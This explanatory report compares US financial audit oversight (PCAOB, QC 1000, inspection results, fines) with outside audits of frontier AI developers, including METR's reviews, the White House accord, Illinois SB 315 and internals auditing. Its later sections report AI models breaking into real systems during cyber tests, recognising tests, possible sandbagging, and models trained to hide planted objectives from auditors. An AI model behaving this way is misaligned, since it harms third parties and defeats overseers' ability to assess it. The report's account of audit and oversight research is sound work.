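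Goelzer also pointed out that the SEC has usually replaced the board when control of the White House changes, since the Supreme Court let it dismiss members at will. So the latest replacement is not unusual in itself. But a member who wants to stay has to consider what the SEC's current chairman thinks of the inspections, much as an auditor has to consider what a client thinks of the audit.

### The outside evaluator that QC 1000 no longer requires

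QC 1000 is the PCAOB's new standard for an audit firm's quality control, the system by which it trains staff, assigns work and checks its own audits. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it by a vote of 3 to 2 that September, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. The standard requires a firm to identify what could damage its audits, design policies to address those risks, and evaluate every year whether the policies work.

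The original version would also have required firms that audit more than 100 issuers to appoint at least one independent person to examine that annual evaluation. Botic noted in the PCAOB's *Inviting Broader Stakeholder Perspectives on Proposed Amendments to QC 1000* that the idea of bringing outsiders into the firms' governance goes back at least to a Treasury committee in 2008.

The firms and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the requirement for an outside evaluator, and some firms said they could not find suitable people. The PCAOB postponed the standard for a year, then dropped the evaluator in September 2026. Logothetis argued that the evaluator would be a weak safeguard, because the firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could dismiss them, which would give them a reason to avoid conflict with the firm (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm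 criticism over implementation*). To make the role independent, someone else would have to control the appointment and the pay, which he thought would be difficult at a private firm.

A familiar objection to having companies pay their own auditors is that it can compromise the auditors' independence. In 2002, Congress responded by keeping audits but changing who chose the auditor. The PCAOB could have considered a similar change here, such as choosing the evaluators itself from a list.

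Botic voted for the amendments as a whole but regretted this one. He had wanted to keep the evaluator at the five firms that audit more than 500 issuers, where he doubted the cost was a serious problem. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors thought the PCAOB had exaggerated the cost by estimating it from company directors' pay, and had overlooked the pressure from private equity owners.

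Other changes reduced the work for firms. A firm that does no audits under PCAOB standards no longer has to design a quality control system for them. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for it in others only if it could have left an opinion without enough evidence or made a conclusion wrong. Firms can also discard quality control records after five years instead of seven (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

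### Inspecting the system as well as the audits

Inspectors currently draw conclusions about a whole firm from a small number of files. Logothetis wants QC 1000 to change this. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* proposes that inspectors examine the firm's quality control directly and use individual files mainly to test whether it works in practice.

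His best argument is that similar faults often have a common cause. If inspectors find the same weak inventory test in six audits, they can cite all six, but the firm will keep making the mistake until it changes its training. He also cited Andersen, where people had known the right accounting answer but the firm had failed to make sure it was followed. The auditor of Adelphia, a cable television company that failed in 2002, had marked the client as risky and assigned a special review partner. According to the government's case, the extra partner made little difference to the final audit. An inspector who checked only whether the firm had a procedure for risky clients would have found no problem.

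The SEC's chief accountant had already urged the PCAOB in December 2025 to consider the same approach, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). Logothetis hopes to test it in 2027 and adopt it fully in 2028, according to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*.

Inspections that concentrate on a firm's quality control may tell investors less, because criticisms of quality control can stay secret. Logothetis says he does not intend this and that clearer reports on individual audits can prevent it. The KPMG scandal suggests another difficulty, because Middendorf's department was responsible for the firm's quality control. Inspectors who wanted to examine the system would have gone first to the people who were cheating them. The ten replacement audits showed how little had changed.

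### The sudden fall in deficiencies in 2025

The PCAOB's latest reports on the four largest firms show a large improvement. The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed without enough evidence, was 26 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, at 13 per cent, but this was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025.

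George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questioned these figures in the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). He first ruled out chance, and EY's results show why. With about 64 inspections a year, EY had about 18 deficient audits in 2024 and 3 in 2025, a total of 21 out of 128. Suppose that nothing had really changed, and that luck alone decided which year each deficient audit fell in. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k audits out of n, the chance that three or fewer would fall in 2025 is:

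Sum for k = 0 to 3 of C(64, k) × C(64, 21 − k) ÷ C(128, 21) ≈ 0.00028

That is about 1 in 3,600. Kramer calculated 1 in 6,000, and 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. EY had the most striking fall of the four, so the chance that any one of them would be so lucky is also relevant. It is still only about 1 in 900.

Sampling error leaves doubt about how far EY's deficiency rate fell. If 10 per cent of its 2025 audits were deficient, a sample of 64 would contain three or fewer deficient audits about one time in nine. If 15 per cent were deficient, this would happen about one time in 110.

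Something must have changed, and it may have been the audits. The firms were already improving. If the earlier trend had continued, the four-firm rate in 2025 would have been 14 to 17 per cent, depending on whether the trend includes 2022. The actual rate was 8 per cent, a difference of about 15 to 23 audits out of roughly 256. But when results improved the year before, the PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement, and Kramer found no such study this time.

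The PCAOB may also have picked fewer risky audits, which would lower the rate even if the firms' work had not improved. Only a very large change in selection could account for EY's results alone.

The third possibility is that someone removed or prevented findings. The PCAOB carried out most of the 2025 inspections before Logothetis and his colleagues arrived in February 2026, so the new board could have influenced them mainly at the end, when firms can contest the draft reports. The reports' dates give some reason to suspect this. In 2025 all four reports were dated 26 February. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Turnover on the board does not explain why the new members were ready to approve two reports in May but not the others.

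Kramer thinks the board is more likely than the SEC to have changed the findings, though he admits this is speculation. His reason is that the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC considers a firm's appeal, and he found no such report. A firm can also win a dispute over findings because the inspectors were wrong. But Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither regulator has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

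Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would settle most of this. If the drafts contained about 20 more findings, the removals would explain the gap, and the firms' letters and the board's votes would show whether the reasons for removal were sound. If the drafts and final reports match, the next questions are how inspectors chose the audits and whether they had become less strict. The PCAOB could test for a change in strictness by having experienced inspectors review files from both years without knowing what their colleagues had found.

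The law keeps these records from the public, but Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, and argues that Congress could demand the documents. Until audit committees or Congress find out what changed, a company should not choose EY over KPMG because of the difference between 5 and 13 per cent.

### Fines, bars and lawsuits

The PCAOB can fine a firm up to $15 million for each intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violation, and an individual up to $750,000. These were the limits in 2002, and inflation has since raised them. The SEC can impose its own penalties and stop accountants from auditing listed companies. Some of the largest recent cases are:

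| Year | Firm | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | KPMG | $50 million | Using the inspection lists and cheating on training tests |
| 2022 | EY | $100 million | Cheating on ethics exams and misleading the SEC's investigators |
| 2023 | Marcum | $13 million | Poor quality control across hundreds of audits |
| 2024 | KPMG Netherlands | $25 million | Cheating on training tests and misleading the PCAOB |
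| 2024 | BF Borgers | $14 million, including its owner's share, and a permanent ban | False claims that its audits met PCAOB standards |
| 2025 | Dutch firms of Deloitte, EY and PwC | $8.5 million in total | Cheating on training tests |

The largest fines mostly punished cheating on tests, which leaves emails and copied answers as evidence. It is harder to prove that a partner gave in to a client over an estimate, though that matters far more to investors.

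Lawsuits can cost an audit firm more than regulatory penalties. Colonial Bank in Alabama failed in 2009 after lending against mortgages that did not exist or already belonged to others. PwC had approved the accounts of the bank's parent company. The government agency that insured the bank's deposits sued PwC, and a judge awarded the agency $625 million in 2018. They settled for $335 million the following year.

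The client in the worked example was worth $63.9 million to its auditor. If exposure led only to a $50 million fine, the firm would make more money by approving misleading accounts, even if it was certain to be caught. With a $100 million fine, refusing would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure was above 64 per cent. With a $335 million settlement, the threshold would be 19 per cent. Fines therefore do not deter firms much unless they also fear losing other clients or being closed down.

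### Too few large firms to lose one

Most of Andersen's employees had never worked on Enron, but they still lost their firm. Its clients moved to competitors, and four large firms remained. According to Kramer, those four now audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market's value.

If another large audit firm closed, some companies would have almost no choice of auditor. Suppose a large bank has one of the four largest firms as its auditor, pays a second to do internal audit work and has a third value its assets. Neither the second nor the third could become its auditor until it stopped that work. If the bank's auditor closed suddenly, only one large firm could take over at once, and that firm might already be struggling to take on hundreds of other clients.

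Prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients avoid billions of dollars in tax. An indictment might have destroyed the firm, as one had destroyed Andersen. The Justice Department instead agreed to drop the case if KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and committed no further wrongdoing. By contrast, when the SEC banned BF Borgers in 2024, hundreds of small companies had to find new auditors quickly, but they had plenty of firms to choose from.

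The four firms know that regulators would hesitate to close them, which weakens the strongest deterrent. Botic warned in December 2025 that mergers funded by private equity might leave fewer firms with more power, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025).

Even a short suspension can put an audit firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's regulator suspended most of the audit work of ChuoAoyama, a large firm affiliated with PwC, for two months because its partners had helped a cosmetics company falsify its accounts. Clients left, and the firm closed the following year. A ban on new clients is less likely to destroy a firm, because existing clients can stay. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young (EY) from taking on new listed clients for six months over its business dealings with a company it audited. In 2023 German regulators imposed a similar two-year ban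 on EY for its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion that probably never existed.

Penalties for individual partners avoid the problem, because none of the firm's clients would have to find another auditor. In the worked example, being caught would cost the lead partner $6 million, so he was better off refusing only if the chance of exposure was above 61 per cent. If a lifetime ban and a larger fine raised that cost to $20 million, the threshold would fall to about 18 per cent.

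## Who audits AI developers now, and on what terms

No law now in force in the United States requires frontier AI developers to submit their models to an outside audit, and the bodies that examine those models do so by agreement with the developers. A developer that falls out with an outside assessor can carry on without one, whereas a listed company that loses its auditor must find another because the law requires an audit. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

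### The assessors and their funders

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about the models' safety. METR says its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Union.

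METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, and that it has to compete with those developers for staff.

METR therefore avoids the issuer-pays model, but it still depends on the companies it assesses for access to the models and documents it needs for its work. If it displeased a company, it would lose that access, whereas an accounting firm would lose a fee.

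The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body. It also helps fund METR, so the two are not entirely independent of each other. In 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

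The institute published its own report on the incident on 4 August. It had designed the test, so it was partly reviewing its own work, but it did make the problem public. It also no longer connects these tests to the internet by default.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. The public learned this from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, where Anthropic also explained that it had since fixed a fault in that version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but a financial auditor's opinion reaches investors in the auditor's own words, whether or not the company likes it.

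Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more assessors, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture shows how much those criteria leave open. The firm, called Andersen Consulting until 2001, once belonged to the same organisation as Arthur Andersen. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, with plans to train about 30,000 of its staff. Ernst & Young was barred from taking on new listed clients in 2004 because of its business dealings with a client. A reasonable outsider would have grounds to ask about Accenture's connection to Anthropic, even though its evaluators may have nothing to do with its Claude business and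 a firm of its size hardly depends on Anthropic.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a series of numbered claims. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

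Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. However, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

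They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

This result resembles a clean opinion on the conclusion combined with a disclaimer on the evidence, and no standard audit opinion fits it. A financial auditor who signed a clean opinion with so little support would have a Part I.A deficiency, even if the accounts turned out to be right. METR could say both that it agreed and that the evidence was weak, because it did not have to choose a standard opinion.

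The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. They called their review relatively lightweight and did not examine the models' weights or activations for it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

But Anthropic had redacted the public version of its risk report. The examples it withheld led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake. The review was useful largely because METR had read both versions.

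METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and questions, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

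### New terms and more redactions

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work inside the company, which cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

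METR published two results of its closer access on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

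The missing evidence matters because it concerns the pace of Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

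The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

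In October, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but left it intact. In November, it had no veto but removed most of the best evidence. Assessors with deeper access see more that a company wants to hide from competitors, so giving them better access does not automatically give the public more information.

Other developers have accepted comparable terms. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. According to METR, each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The public report said that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, apart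 from a few items it noted.

### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses.

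The last point rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant in this position would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

American regulators sometimes punish auditors for such ties. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million after the SEC found that two of its partners had become too close to executives at companies they audited. One partner was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had spent heavily on travel and entertainment with a client's chief financial officer.

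METR struggles to find independent assessors because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or have friends who still work for one. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. A strict cooling-off period would exclude some of the most capable assessors, but a rule against assessing close friends or former partners would exclude far fewer.

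State authority would not remove the familiarity threat either. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings in which colleagues assigned to Goldman Sachs seemed reluctant to challenge the bank.

Even an assessor without formal powers can lead a company to examine its own records more closely. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the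 fourth incident when it did if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps: each company is to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord also states that turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

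This closely resembles the audit of internal controls that many listed companies must have. The accord also borrows the idea of a board committee, but the committee's stated task is to read the reports, not to choose the auditor.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December each would set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the other deadlines:

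| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. There is no deadline for them to finish, or for deciding who may serve as an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether it will publish anything. The auditor's task has also become vaguer. Auditors are used to assessing whether controls work, but "monitor model safety" could mean anything from reading a quarterly report to examining the weights.

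A company that misses these deadlines won't break any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so its force depends on public embarrassment and the administration's continued interest.

### Illinois from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe its main requirements in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

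The audit duty applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trained a frontier model with less computing would not be covered. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls for compliance.

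The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The Act forbids the developer and auditor to have financial interests in each other or to agree on pay that depends on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted copy with a summary.

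Most of what the auditor will check comes from the developer. The Act requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Suppose the framework requires a new model to score below 80 per cent on a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon, and the developer releases a model that scores 74. The auditor can inspect the records, confirm the score and report that the developer complied. The auditor need not determine whether 80 was a sensible limit, or whether the model deliberately did badly on the test.

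Accounting has a weaker version of this problem, because managers choose their own estimates but have to follow accounting rules written by others. Illinois, by contrast, specifies which subjects a developer's framework must cover but mostly leaves its content to the developer.

A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. For the largest developers, publicity from a bad report would probably matter more than the fines.

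### Europe, other states and Congress

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

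OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the underlying Act. The code asks developers to give evaluators access suited to the test, which may include access to model internals but does not have to.

Neither New York's nor California's frontier AI law requires an outside audit. New York's legislators dropped an audit clause from theirs, and Connecticut is trying outside verification only as a pilot.

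In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, an arrangement closer to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Neither bill was law on 4 December 2026, and neither would override a stronger state law such as Illinois's. Under either bill, the new regulator's demands would largely determine whether evaluators looked inside a model.

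### How the new rules compare with company audits

The table compares the main arrangements with the safeguards for financial audits. It leaves out the bills in Congress, as well as New York and Connecticut, which have no general audit duty.

| | US company audits | METR at Anthropic | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Audit committee appoints, company pays | Anthropic grants access, donors pay METR | Company hires | Developer hires | Developer arranges the evaluation |
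| Barred services and ties | A list of services, and financial stakes in the client | No equity or dependence, under Anthropic's own criteria | "Independent", without detail | Mutual financial interests and result-dependent pay | Evaluator must be independent |
| Rotation | Lead partner after five years | None | None | None | None |
| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB | None | None | None | None |
| Penalties | Fines and bans for auditors | None | None | Fines for developers | Fines for developers under the AI Act |
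| Model internals | Not applicable | Possible under the new access, but not part of the October review | Not specified | Not required, since the audit checks compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Possible, depending on the test |

The AI arrangements are weakest on the last two safeguards used in financial auditing, inspection and penalties. No outside body can inspect the files of METR or an Illinois auditor to check whether the work supports the conclusion. The fines in Illinois and Europe apply to the developer. An auditor that is too lenient may lose its reputation or face a lawsuit, but none of these arrangements gives a regulator the power to bar it from auditing.

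The lack of rotation matters less for now, because most of these relationships are only a year or two old. The small number of clients is a more immediate problem. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and had no other income, each would provide about 16.7 per cent, which is over the threshold. A large consulting firm would be well below the threshold but more likely to have other business with the developers.

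An auditor also needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests.

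She therefore wants outside assessors to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other researchers could then judge the assessors' reasoning, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. This would partly make up for the lack of an inspector like the PCAOB, but only when the evidence is public. When Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in November, outsiders could no longer check METR's judgement or Anthropic's.

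## Setting up an independent audit of a model's internals

An Illinois auditor will be able to confirm that a developer followed its own safety rules without looking inside a model. An internals audit is harder because the auditor has to judge what the model has learned to pursue, using its internal workings and often its training data.

Whoever sets up an independent audit of a model's internals has to decide what Congress decided in 2002 about auditors' payment, other services, staff and inspection. They also have to decide how much the auditor may see. AI developers have mostly set the limits on access themselves, whereas a listed company that withheld its books from its auditor would not get a clean opinion.

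### What the developer must supply

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, which lead to its answer. An outsider with black-box access sees only the answers, while one with white-box access can also study the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between the two.

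Black-box tests are less reliable if a model can recognise them and behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access. That month, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training improves both until the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

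The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never mentioned this. The tool's descriptions sometimes include false details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

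Asking a model about its aims is a poor substitute for auditing its internals. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reports unreliably on itself, even when researchers have trained it to have a hidden objective and so know what that objective is.

An auditor therefore needs a good deal from the developer:

| The developer supplies | The auditor can then |
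|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, alter it and train it further |
| Activations | Look for signs of things the model does not put into words |
| Earlier versions of the model | See what each stage of training changed |
| Training data and records | Trace odd behaviour to the examples that may have taught it |
| Interpretability tools | Turn activations into something a person can read |
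| Computing power | Run those tools and repeat tests many times |
| Staff time | Ask how the developer trained the model, and why |

A developer could hand over every file and still prevent a thorough audit by providing too few chips. Anthropic's tool, for example, writes hundreds of word fragments for every activation it describes, so it needs too much computing power to use on the whole of a long transcript.

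*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that developers will refuse access to their models' internals as long as it could expose trade secrets. It proposes secure hardware that would give the auditor analytical signals without revealing the weights, and would control what information leaves the system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not stop evaluations that are critical to safety.

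*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests simpler precautions, such as having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. But a developer that monitors the devices could also learn the auditor's tests and train its next model to pass them. The paper therefore also proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent.

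### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

One way to test an internals audit is to hide something in a model and ask auditors to find it. Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind in March 2025, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*.

The researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of them, including the belief that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, so it put chocolate in its recipes and had dozens of other odd habits. Anthropic then trained it to conceal the objective. To win, an auditor had to find the single objective behind all the habits.

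*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams searched the model without knowing the answer, and three found it. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns that a person can label.

People who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that the agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Success depended on interpretability tools and a way of searching the training data. Anthropic had used the same exercise to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results.

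In 2026 Anthropic withheld the training data from the auditors. Those with the new tool for describing activations found the model's objective between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Those without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The older tools had worked by helping auditors trace the strange behaviour back to the training data, which they no longer had.

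Whoever controls the auditor's access therefore influences what the audit finds. If a developer withheld its training data and its best tool, even an honest auditor would probably find nothing, and the developer could truthfully announce that result as the outcome of an independent audit. The audit report should list everything the auditor asked for and did not get. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards already allow.

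### What later tests found

Researchers have since tried other methods on an open copy of Anthropic's model. *Diff Mining* measures how training changed the model's likelihood of using particular words. The method found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. An outside auditor could use it only if the developer also supplied a version of the model from before that training.

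More access does not always help, however. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right 35.5 per cent of the time.

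The most successful tool raised this to 58 per cent without using model internals. It had another AI model write many varied opening passages, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations helped in some cases. With sparse autoencoders, the agent identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But on the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

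The agent often failed to use evidence from its tools. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable auditor might do better. The results suggest that an internals audit should include extensive black-box testing, and that a contract granting access to weights is not enough to ensure a good audit.

In October 2026, *How to train your model organism* reported that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that readily put their planted bias into words. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This is discouraging because a model concealing its aims would presumably say little about them.

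### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report should state how much confidence it justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels, each with its own access and independence requirements:

| Level | Length | Main access | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model, and some internal documents | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
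| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, income from varied sources, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any process or decision | Someone other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, visits at short notice | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

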